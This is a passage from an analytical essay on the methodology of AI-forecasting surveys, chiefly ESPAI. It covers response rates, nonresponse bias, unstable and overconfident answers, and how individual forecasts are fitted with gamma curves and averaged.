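This method doesn't ask anyone how far the field has come, so it doesn't need a unit for measuring progress. But it ignores almost everything people know about current systems, and gives the same answer whether the programs of 2026 can barely play draughts or can do most of a programmer's job. The first-year probability also depends on which past technologies count as similar. Kahneman and Tversky describe the same difficulty with books, where a broad class provides good statistics but poor comparisons, and a narrow class has the opposite problem. The result is best used as a starting point and then adjusted, possibly by a lot, in light of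 other evidence.

Survey organisers can also encourage an outside view by showing respondents base rates (how often, or how fast, similar things have happened) before they answer. Some forecasting tournaments train people to begin with base rates. The thesis research suggests that having the information is not enough. Students knew that they had finished earlier projects late, but attributed the delays to special circumstances that they thought would not recur. In one experiment, Buehler and colleagues removed the optimistic bias by instructing people to connect their past experiences with the new prediction.

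An AI survey could change the unit of its question, as Kahneman and Tversky recommend for cost estimates. They suggest that a planner estimating the percentage by which a project will exceed its budget is more likely to remember other projects than one estimating its cost. Before asking about HLMI, the organisers of ESPAI could ask how many years researchers' forecasts of AI milestones are usually off by, and in which direction.

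The organisers' choice of examples can bias the answers. The lightning example in the 2023 extinction experiment, for instance, may have lowered people's estimates. A researcher who has just read about the long wait for fusion power will probably give a later date for HLMI than one who has just read how quickly Go programs went from weak play to beating champions. The organisers could show different examples to randomly chosen groups and publish the difference, as they already do with fixed-year and fixed-probability questions.

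## Who is asked and who answers

There is no register of AI experts, so survey organisers need a rule for deciding who counts as one. ESPAI selects people by where they have published. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About one in seven replied, so the forecasts depend both on the selection rule and on which authors were willing to spend a quarter of an hour answering.

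### From author lists to answers

| Stage in 2023 | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected from publications | about 21,800 | |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 | 92% |
| Working addresses | 18,459 | 92% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 85% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 95% |

The published response rate of 15% counts only working addresses. Nearly all of the loss comes before anyone has seen a question.

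A publication rule is transparent, since anyone can rebuild the list and check it, but it is also crude. A student with one co-authored paper counts as much as the founder of a field, and an engineer who builds large models but never publishes is left out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several objections, including one from Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, that the list omitted the main conferences on AI ethics.

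Adding technical venues seems to make little difference. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML. When Grace and colleagues compared authors from those two conferences with authors from the four added venues, the dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by about three months. The dates for full automation of labor differed by about six years, which is small for a forecast 93 years away. But all six venues publish mostly technical work, so the comparison doesn't show how ethicists or unpublished engineers would have answered.

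A larger survey from University College London, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), used a different list and had more than 4,000 respondents, 71% of them with PhDs according to Tech Brew (2025). AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI and so isn't a neutral judge, objects that the London team chose its population by an opaque method and got a response rate of only 4%. The extra respondents add little precision in any case. The margin of error on a percentage is at most about 1.9 points with 2,778 randomly chosen people, and about 1.5 with 4,260. These margins don't account for the possibility that people who reply may think differently from people who don't.

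### Paying people and hiding the topic

In 2023 the ESPAI organisers tested whether payment would raise the response rate. In a pilot, they offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone, including the other pilot group. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

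A reward gives people with no interest in the future of AI a reason to answer, so the sample should depend less on opinion, but it probably appeals more to students than to well-paid company researchers. Doubling the reward to $100 may not help. When a critic suggested that amount in the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Grace replied that she had tried it the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate." The critic found that hard to believe, and Grace gave no figures.

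The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. However, it linked to earlier surveys and included some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so a curious or well-informed recipient could work out more. In 2022 Grace had tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for warning about advanced AI. Each combination of logos had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. She doesn't call this a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the email.

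Some people may still have left after seeing the questions. About 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey answered nothing. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third mentioned human extinction.

### What a 15% response rate can hide

Suppose 40% of respondents think advanced AI has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If 15% of the population replied and we assume nothing about the rest, the true share could be anywhere from 6% (no one else holds the view) to 91% (everyone else does). With a response rate of 60%, the range would be 24% to 64%. The critic who suggested the larger reward pointed out that *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, asks for a response rate above 60%.

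Few large surveys of professionals would meet that standard. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. ESPAI's response rate is therefore ordinary, but its results could still be heavily biased.

A narrower range requires an assumption about how strongly opinion affects the decision to reply. Let *q* be the share of respondents who hold the view, and let *k* be how many times as likely holders are to respond as other people. Then

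share in the population = *q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))

If researchers who hold a view are three times as likely to respond to a survey as those who don't, and 40% of respondents hold it, then the share in the surveyed population is 0.4/(0.4 + 3 × 0.6), or about 18%. For example, if 2,000 of 11,000 researchers hold the view, and 30% of them and 10% of the others reply, the organisers receive 600 answers from those who hold it and 900 from the rest, so 40% of the 1,500 respondents hold it.

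| Holders' chance of responding, relative to others | Share among respondents | Share in the population |
|---|---|---|
| two-thirds as likely | 40% | 50% |
| equally likely | 40% | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 40% | 31% |
| 2 times | 40% | 25% |
| 3 times | 40% | 18% |

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised the threefold case in reply to the same critic and argued that it was implausibly large. He noted that the survey's topic was vague and that even visible differences, such as seniority or working in industry, changed response rates by a factor of only about 1.5. He thought the true figure behind a reported 40% might be 30% or 50%. Comparing against these visible differences is sensible, although interest in a subject could affect people's decision to answer questions about it more than their job title does.

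Nonresponse bias affects dates less than percentages of this kind. If researchers who expect HLMI earlier than the median researcher does were 1.5 times as likely to respond as the others, the respondents' median date would fall at the population's 42nd percentile instead of the 50th.

### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

To check directly for bias, the organisers also drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and used public information to find, or guess, each person's gender, region, citations, employer and PhD start year.

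| Group | Participation | How its answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | slightly more hopeful about the effects of HLMI |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as average | no significant difference in HLMI dates |
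| Asia | 84% as likely to respond as average | expect HLMI 11 years earlier (those who took their first degree in Asia) |

Only the last row clearly affects the HLMI date. About 39% of the people who answered the HLMI question and gave a region had studied in Asia as undergraduates. If they were 84% as likely to respond as average, their true share would be about 46%. Moving seven percentage points of the sample to a group whose forecast is 11 years earlier would bring the overall date forward by less than a year. Women made up only about one in ten of either group, so their absence can't change the date much.

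Citation counts are harder to rule out as a source of bias. Margaret Mitchell ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email asking her to do more work, and she guessed that junior people would be over-represented. The citation comparison supports her guess. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citations on HLMI forecasts, but they compared four groups of fewer than 65 people each, too few to rule out a difference of several years. Respondents with at least 20 years in their field were slightly less likely to put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at 5% or more (48%, compared with 58% of all respondents).

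The larger limitation is that this comparison measures researchers' traits but not their opinions. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond in every region and at every career stage, the two samples would still look identical.

Respondents' interest in the subject provides some evidence on whether enthusiasts skewed the results. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of the 7.6% were enthusiasts, removing them would move the median no further than the current 46th or 54th percentile. AI Impacts adds that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about social impacts gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

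It is less clear how closely interest and worry are linked, because the published breakdowns conflict. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about social impacts put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. In another, what appears to be the same group has a median of 5% for that outcome, and both figures can't be right if the groups are the same. The lower figure is more plausible, because only 38% of all respondents gave 10% or more, and the group sizes in the first table would mean that hardly any respondents had moderate interest.

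### Objections to the questions and the funding

Some researchers decline to take part because they object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the 2023 questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume HLMI will exist, since not every researcher accepts that it will. He also said that almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

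The objection about assuming HLMI applies to one of the questions about catastrophe. The three versions of ESPAI's extinction question did not assume HLMI, and their medians were still 5% or 10%, so the assumption doesn't seem to have produced the result. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because someone who can't say how a catastrophe would happen may still type 5%, and the survey records that number just as it would a considered estimate.

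The same profession can also look worried or calm depending on the question. The London team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential fears made up a small fraction of the 3,718 answers. Nearly a quarter mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use. This is compatible with ESPAI's 5%, because a researcher can think that extinction has a 1-in-20 chance and still name misuse first if she considers misuse almost certain.

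Critics also point to AI Impacts' funding. It has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. One of them, Open Philanthropy, helped pay for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts replied in October 2025 that funding for such work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one funder. Grace adds that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on rewards to reduce bias while feeling obliged to the donors to introduce it.

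That is a fairly good answer to the charge of deliberate slanting, but a weaker one to the concern that funders influence which surveys exist. Even if everyone involved is honest, a foundation that worries about extinction can pay for a survey with several questions on the subject, while nobody pays for an equally large one about discrimination or privacy. ESPAI is less one-sided than that, because it also included questions about misinformation, inequality and biased systems, and half of the respondents saw those questions before any mention of extinction.

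Dietterich's refusal shows that people do decline because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain themselves. Twelve did, and two of them wanted to prevent the outcomes they expected from such research. AI Impacts guesses that 10% of non-respondents might have reasons like these, though it doubts the number is that high. Even 10% would have a limited effect on the results. If those people all rejected a view that 40% of respondents hold, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share would be about 37%.

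### Region

Forecasts differ most consistently by where respondents took their first degree. In 2016 the aggregate forecast put a 50% chance of HLMI 30 years away among researchers who had studied in Asia and 74 years away among those who had studied in North America, according to AI Impacts. The gap in 2023 was 11 years, but that compares Asia with all other regions combined, so the two figures don't show how much the difference has shrunk. Respondents who had studied in Asia also gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment in 2023, 10% against 5% for North America and Europe.

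Nobody has explained the difference, but it can create false trends. If the gap stayed at its 2023 size and the share of authors who studied in Asia rose by 20 percentage points between two surveys, the HLMI date would move about two years earlier even if nobody changed their mind. Organisers could avoid this by weighting every survey to the same mix of regions.

Researchers seem not to notice how much they disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. In 2016, more than half of those asked thought their view differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's, and in 2023, 44% still thought so.

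### Forecasters, the public and company leaders

AI specialists and superforecasters disagree most about extreme outcomes. In a 2022 tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The groups were small, and the experts' 95% interval ran from about 0.5% to 10%. In a pilot study described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), specialists in AI forecasting gave a 20% chance that AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024, while superforecasters gave 8%. But neither group consistently expects faster progress. On LEAP's 2026 question about the date of AGI, the two groups' medians were only three years apart, and the superforecasters' was earlier.

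The public's answers are sometimes close to the specialists'. In ESPAI, 86% of respondents thought that AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and about 80% of American voters in a 2023 Harvard poll were worried about misinformation from AI. But Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the public and superforecasters both expected slower progress than AI experts did.

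Company leaders give much earlier dates than any of these panels. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. LEAP's experts later said 2050 and ESPAI's respondents had said 2047, though for different milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power give dates in the 2030s, between those of the leaders and the panels.

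The leaders of AI companies know about systems that outsiders haven't seen. They also raise money on the promise of those systems, and people who thought AGI was a century away would probably not have founded or run such companies. The forecasts of three chief executives therefore can't replace a survey of a sample of their employees.

ESPAI doesn't supply that sample either. It reaches company researchers only if they publish, and those it reaches are less likely to reply. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research." In 2023, ESPAI's respondents had dated the automation of AI researchers later than any of the 39 tasks and later than the other three occupations that everyone was asked about. Three years of progress explain some of the contrast, and a petition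 attracts people who agree with it. But the contrast still suggests that a random sample of staff at these companies, asked ESPAI's own questions, might give very different dates.

### Is machine learning the right expertise?

Grace and colleagues doubt their respondents' skill at forecasting, and also say that AI researchers may lack knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. How much this matters depends on the milestone. A machine-learning researcher is well placed to judge when a program will be able to fine-tune a language model without help. To predict when labor will be fully automated, she would also need to know what surgeons and electricians do, how fast robots are getting cheaper, and whether investors will keep paying for larger computers.

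In 2023 Grace and colleagues took the occupations that AI researchers had named as among the last to be automated and sorted them into standard job categories. The most common was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Research in computing may be harder to automate than nursing, but it seems at least as likely that people see the difficulties in work they know and overlook them in work they don't, in which case a panel of nurses might well have named nursing as the last job to be automated.

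In ESPAI, researchers' forecasts of the date of HLMI did not vary significantly with citations or years in the field, but they did vary with the continent where the researchers went to university. If technical knowledge drove the forecasts, researchers with more of it should give different answers from those with less. Small groups may have hidden an effect of seniority, but the contrast suggests that the forecasts depend a good deal on general attitudes towards technology that researchers share with the people around them.

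Christiano thinks that most respondents have not thought much about the subject, and that this is a bigger complication than non-response. Choosing people who have thought about it creates a different problem, since many of them took it up because they already believed advanced AI was near or dangerous. Joshua Blake, who reviewed the 2023 survey in the same discussion, noted a milder version of this problem among AI researchers in general, who would probably not have entered the field if they thought it had no future.

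Organisers could divide the questions according to what each group knows, so that a specialist in computer vision is not asked when a machine will replace a surgeon. Machine-learning researchers would forecast technical abilities, people in each occupation would say which abilities their job requires, and economists would estimate the costs. This would be slower than emailing 20,000 authors, and someone would still have to combine the answers.

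## Errors and instability in individual answers

Every ESPAI forecast starts as three numbers from one respondent, which analysts treat as points on a probability curve the respondent already had in mind. Most answers fit a possible curve. But some people who answered again three years later gave very different numbers, and research on other subjects suggests that the ranges people state are much too narrow.

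### Answers that cannot be right

In 2023, 2,752 people gave 17,793 answers about milestones. Grace and colleagues removed up to 1,356 of them (7.6%) before the analysis.

| Reason for removal | Answers |
|---|---|
| Incomplete | 568 |
| Probabilities fell with time | 555 |
| Probabilities added up to 100%, and the same person gave falling ones elsewhere | 117 |
| No numeric year | 95 |
| No numeric probability | 21 |

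Answers with falling probabilities were only 3% of the total but came from about 7% of the people. Grace and colleagues count these people as 206 in one part of their appendix and 196 in another. They also give two counts, 67 and 7, for the people whose probabilities added up to 100%. The first discrepancy is too small to matter, but the count of 7 cannot be right, because seven people would have had to give almost 17 such answers each and the survey asked each person at most 11 milestone questions.

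If a respondent divides 100% among three periods instead of giving cumulative probabilities, analysts can detect the mistake only if she expects some milestone soon. For a laundry robot, she might answer 60%, 30% and 10%, which is impossible because cumulative probabilities can't fall. If all her milestones seem distant to her, her probabilities rise as valid forecasts do, so her answers stay in the data. Respondents who gave at least one answer with falling probabilities gave 2.7 on average, out of about 6.5 answers. Consistently misreading the question would produce this pattern, but so would carelessness.

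The analysts could correct some mistakes. When someone entered a calendar year instead of a number of years, the analysts subtracted the survey year, 2023, so 2033 became 10. They did this for any number between 2000 and 3000, so the answer of a person who meant 2,500 years would be changed to 477.

### Zero, 100% and "never"

Taken literally, a probability of 0% means that no evidence could change the respondent's mind. Hardly anyone can be that certain about AI decades ahead, yet people often enter zero. In 2016, 27 researchers estimated the chance that within ten years an AI could match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest. Zhang and colleagues' tables show answers from 0% to 100%, with the middle half between 1% and 10%. Since 0% and 100% cannot both be right, at least one respondent was certain of something false. Another respondent gave a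 0% chance that an AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker within 20 years. Zhang and colleagues count that milestone as achieved in 2019, three years later.

Some extreme answers probably come from people misunderstanding the question. In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half the funding, half the researchers and so on. They found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that people had misread the question.

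The methods description includes no special rule for milestone answers of 0% or 100%. The smooth curves fitted to the answers never quite reach either value, so the analysis treats certainty as near-certainty. Someone who answers 0% for all three dates creates a bigger problem, because any sufficiently late curve fits those answers about equally well, and the fitting program then chooses a date the respondent never gave.

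The analysts' rule for handling answers of "never" changed between surveys. In 2022 they entered the largest number that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 they entered 100 million years. They report that the 2023 results did not depend on the exact value. They made a similar substitution in the fractional-progress question, where three people said that their area had covered 0% of the distance to human level. To avoid dividing by zero, the analysts changed this to 0.00000000098989%. For someone with five years in the area, the formula then gives about 500 billion years. Such numbers can badly distort an average, though not a median.

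### Asking the same people again

People with settled beliefs should give similar answers when surveyed again, unless something has happened to change their minds. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted the 352 respondents to the 2016 survey again, and 84 replied. Among the 49 with matched answers, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. A shift of that size would appear by chance about one time in ten even if nobody had changed their mind.

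The later date came mostly from one question format. Among the 27 people who gave years, the median for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, and the median for a 90% chance rose from 97 to 100. Among the 22 who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Both groups saw the same three years of AI news, so the difference between them probably reflects chance or the format.

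The median can stay steady even when individuals change their answers in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues do not list individual answers about HLMI, but ten rows in their tables on narrower milestones each contain just one panel member, so each shows how one person's answer changed. The same person may appear in more than one row.

| Milestone | Quantity | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
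| Putnam competition | years to 50% | 200 | 5 |
| Bestselling novel | years to 50% | 50 | 70 |
| Grouping images of unfamiliar objects | years to 50% | 5 | 10 |
| Putnam competition | chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% |
| Grouping images of unfamiliar objects | chance within 10 years | 0% | 25% |
| Translation | chance within 10 years | 20% | 60% |
| Telephone banking | chance within 10 years | 1% | 10% |
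| Top 40 song | chance within 10 years | 20% | 10% |
| Transcribing speech | chance within 10 years | 75% | 99% |
| Atari games | chance within 10 years | 90% | 99% |

Seven of the ten forecasts became more optimistic, even though the 2019 wording was stricter. In 2019 respondents estimated when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", while in 2016 they estimated only when it would be feasible. Some of the changes look like learning, since translation and speech programs improved quickly in those years. But the person in the top row moved a date from 2216 to 2024. Three years of news seems unlikely to shift a carefully considered forecast by almost two centuries, so the original 200 years probably meant something like "not in my lifetime".

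LEAP provides a larger sample over a shorter period. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

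Many individuals' answers changed much more than the average, which rose by only 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters because most of the large changes cancelled out. Staying within one level is also a lenient test of stability, because electricity and agriculture are one level apart. The question was about impact rather than timing, so the results do not show whether the same people would have given the same date for AGI twice.

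We can't tell how much of the change in either panel's answers is noise and how much is learning, because AI progressed between the two rounds. Organisers could measure the noise by repeating a few questions after two or three weeks, when respondents have learned little but have probably forgotten their exact numbers.

The answers one person gives in a single sitting can also be checked for consistency. Someone with a settled view of the pace of AI should give early dates for most milestones or late dates for most. Zhang and colleagues checked whether people who expected HLMI sooner also expected narrower milestones sooner, and found no significant correlation. Each person forecast only three of those milestones, so noise could have hidden a weak relationship. Still, if researchers based their answers on a general picture of AI progress, one would expect some correlation among nearly 300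 people.

### How much researchers think they agree

Few researchers see themselves as outliers on the date of HLMI. In 2023, 10% of the 671 people asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher, while 46% chose "a moderate amount" and the rest "not much". The "not much" group was larger in 2016, although AI Impacts notes that predictions varied a lot.

These answers are not strictly wrong, because "not much" is not a specific amount. More than half of the group could be close to the typical view if opinions were bunched around the middle. But researchers' forecasts vary widely even for narrow tasks. In 2016, 18 people estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants. The middle half of their answers ranged from 11 to 65 years, and the full range was 5 to 1,000 years.

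Respondents were more willing to see error outside their profession. In 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher who thinks that her colleagues roughly agree with her forecast, and that worried outsiders are confused, has little reason to doubt it. The organisers could properly measure how far respondents misjudge their colleagues' views by asking each one to guess the median answer of the others.

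### Ranges that are too narrow

A respondent who gives one date for a 10% chance and another for a 90% chance has stated an 80% range. If she is well calibrated, 80% of the milestones she forecasts should arrive inside her ranges. Psychologists call the share of true values that fall inside the stated ranges the hit rate, and they usually measure it with facts they can look up, such as the population of a country.

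*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the true value, the ranges typically contain it only about half the time. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that the ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be, given how much people knew.

The median 2023 respondent who supplied years gave HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years and a 90% chance within 50. If one person had given that range and it were only 40% as wide as it should be, the correct width would be about 112 years instead of 45. Most of the extra width would have to be at the late end, because the early end is only five years away. On a ratio scale, where going from 5 to 10 years counts as much as from 50 to 100, the corrected range would run from about 1 year to 280. These calculations are illustrations rather than forecasts, since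 the 40% comes from the worst cases and from other subjects, but they show that a range of the correct width might be too wide to tell us much about when to expect HLMI.

Expertise does not eliminate overconfidence. McKenzie and colleagues asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego about both the industry and the university. People gave ranges that were centred closer to the truth on the subject they knew well, but those ranges were also narrower. These effects offset each other, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. By analogy, an AI researcher may give a more accurate middle date than a layperson, but the true date may fall outside the researcher's range just as often.

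Ranges contain the truth more often when people are asked for each end separately. In one method, people give a low and a high number that they are 80% sure the truth lies between. In the other, they give a number they are 90% sure is too low, then one they are 90% sure is too high. Both methods should produce the same range, but Mandelkern and a co-author describe a study in which the range contained the truth 39% of the time with the first method and 57% with the second. *The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) compares the benefit to that of telling people to consider the opposite of what they believe, since each limit makes them think again. ESPAI's fixed-probabilities question already asks for its dates separately, so it avoids the worst version of this overconfidence.

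*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested a further change, a four-step version of the usual three-point procedure. In the three-point procedure, the researcher chooses a confidence level, and the expert gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess. In the four-step procedure, the expert gives the same three numbers and then says how confident she is that the range contains the truth. An analyst can then rescale the range to a different confidence level. For example, if she gives 10 to 30 years with a best guess of 20 and is 60% confident, multiplying the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60 produces an 80% range of roughly 7 to 33 years.

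Speirs-Bridge and colleagues asked 45 specialists in infectious disease and public health and 34 ecologists and biologists to estimate quantities in their own fields. Across the three studies, 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much better than earlier results. The advantage over the three-point procedure was moderate, but its confidence interval ranged from almost zero to very large.

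Errors also depend on which probabilities a survey asks about. The 2020 paper cites an experiment by Budescu and Du in which 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide. This is a reason to ask about 25% and 75%, as LEAP did for AGI, in addition to ESPAI's 10% and 90%.

People may not mean their ranges literally. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment in which Teigen and Jørgensen asked people for 90% ranges and then asked them how often those ranges would be right. Their estimates were far lower than 90%, for example 50%. Perhaps they wanted to be informative, since "between 2 and 500 years" is safe but tells the reader almost nothing. If so, people give narrow ranges partly out of politeness, and they know more about their own uncertainty than the ranges suggest. The fourth question that Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues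 added lets them report that uncertainty.

### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

Two popular suspicions are that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, and that they always predict it is about 20 years away. Much of the evidence on both comes from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive.

The suspicion about lifetimes is called the Maes-Garreau law. The writer Kevin Kelly proposed it after hearing about an informal study by the computer scientist Pattie Maes. According to AI Impacts, Maes looked for people who had publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds to computers, and compared their predicted dates with the years in which they would turn seventy. She reportedly found a strong match. Kelly learned of the study through the roboticist Rodney Brooks, so the evidence is third-hand.

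If the Maes-Garreau law held for human-level AI, older people would tend to predict much shorter waits than younger people. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait in a later version of Armstrong and Sotala's data, so age explains about 0.03% of the variation. Armstrong and Sotala also found evidence against the law, using a different method. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who had left university longer ago gave slightly earlier dates for HLMI, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

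The law fails as a general account of AI forecasts, although the predictions vary so much that a weak effect could go undetected. Mind uploading may be a special case, because someone who hopes to escape death that way has a personal reason to want it within their lifetime.

### Always 20 years away

Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and non-experts alike most often predicted AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Such a date is convenient for the person making the prediction because it is close enough to attract attention but far enough away that nobody will check it soon. In an earlier post on the same data, *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?*, Armstrong started from the stereotype that people predict AI 20 to 30 years ahead, found it did not quite fit, and noted that 15 to 25 would. Choosing the window after seeing the data makes the cluster look more impressive than it is.

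Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet had produced the study's result that experts and non-experts were indistinguishable. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The study therefore no longer shows that expertise makes no difference, but the cluster does not depend on telling the groups apart.

The collection is also a poor sample of opinion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes that people who expected AI soon were probably more likely to say so in public. Surveys reduce this problem by asking everyone on a list, and their results fit the 20-year pattern less well. Among ESPAI respondents who gave years, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 40 years in 2016 and 20 years in 2023. Only the 2023 figure fits the pattern, whereas a habit of always answering "20 years" would have produced the same median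 both times.

A forecast that always puts human-level AI 20 years away is not necessarily biased. Suppose human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year. The chance of 20 years without it is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so the median wait is 20 years. If a year passes without it, the next year's chance is still 3.4%, so the median wait is still 20 years. A forecaster should lower her estimate of the yearly chance as years pass without human-level AI and raise it when the technology improves, but the two adjustments can roughly cancel.

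## From three numbers to a group forecast

ESPAI's headline date, such as 2047 for HLMI, is the year in which the average of the respondents' fitted curves reaches 50%. That date depends heavily on how the analysts combine the curves and on their decision to keep answers about HLMI separate from those about full automation of labor (FAOL). The type of curve they fit has little effect.

### Fitting and averaging

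Grace and colleagues use gamma distributions, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%. Two numbers define each curve. The scale, θ, stretches it along the time axis, and the shape, *k*, controls how slowly it starts. If *k* is 1, the milestone has the same chance of arriving in every year that it hasn't yet arrived. If *k* is larger, that chance starts near zero and grows. The probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years is

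F(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) × ∫ *x*ᵏ⁻¹ e⁻ˣ d*x*, integrated from *x* = 0 to *x* = *t*/θ

where Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1. A respondent has given three pairs of a year *t* and a probability *p*. The fitting program looks for the *k* and θ that make the total squared error as small as possible:

squared error = Σ (*p* − F(*t*))²

Suppose three people answer in the fixed-probabilities format. Ana gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. Ben expects it much sooner than Ana, and Cleo much later.

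| Respondent | Years to 10%, 50%, 90% | Shape *k* | Scale θ | Fitted probabilities for those years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2, 5, 10 | 3.0 | 1.87 years | 9%, 50%, 90% |
| Ana | 5, 20, 50 | 1.6 | 15.5 years | 9%, 50%, 90% |
| Cleo | 50, 100, 200 | 3.7 | 30.3 years | 12%, 48%, 92% |

The curves for Ana and Ben come within a percentage point of each of their answers. Cleo's curve misses each of hers by about two points, because no gamma curve fits all her dates exactly.

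The analysts then average the curves at each date. With *N* respondents, the aggregate forecast is

G(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ F(*t*)

where the sum runs over the respondents' curves.

| Years from now | Ben | Ana | Cleo | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 24% | 0% | 38% | 24% |
| 20 | 100% | 50% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 90% | 12% | 67% | 90% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 48% | 83% | 99% |
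| 200 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 97% | 100% |

The mean reaches 50% at 20 years, so a survey of these three people would report that date. But only Ana is unsure about year 20. Ben is almost certain the milestone will have arrived by then, and Cleo is almost certain it won't have.

### Does the gamma curve distort the answers?

In his 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski criticised the fitting step on two grounds. A curve with two adjustable parameters can always pass through two of a respondent's points but usually not all three, so the fitted curve departs from what people said even at the dates where their beliefs are known. He also noted that the earlier analyses never justified choosing the gamma family.

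His second criticism is that the program minimizes squared error, so when a gamma curve can't fit all three points, it tends to match two exactly and ignore the third. In his examples, the ignored point is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave more than 99.98%. That changes the odds from 9:1 to about 7,000:1, a factor of 777. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor in this way.

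The program fits the outer answers poorly because, under this formula, missing them can add little to the penalty. If a curve is too high at the 90% point, the error there can be at most 10 percentage points, so the penalty can't exceed 0.1², or 0.01. At the 50% point, the penalty can reach 0.25.

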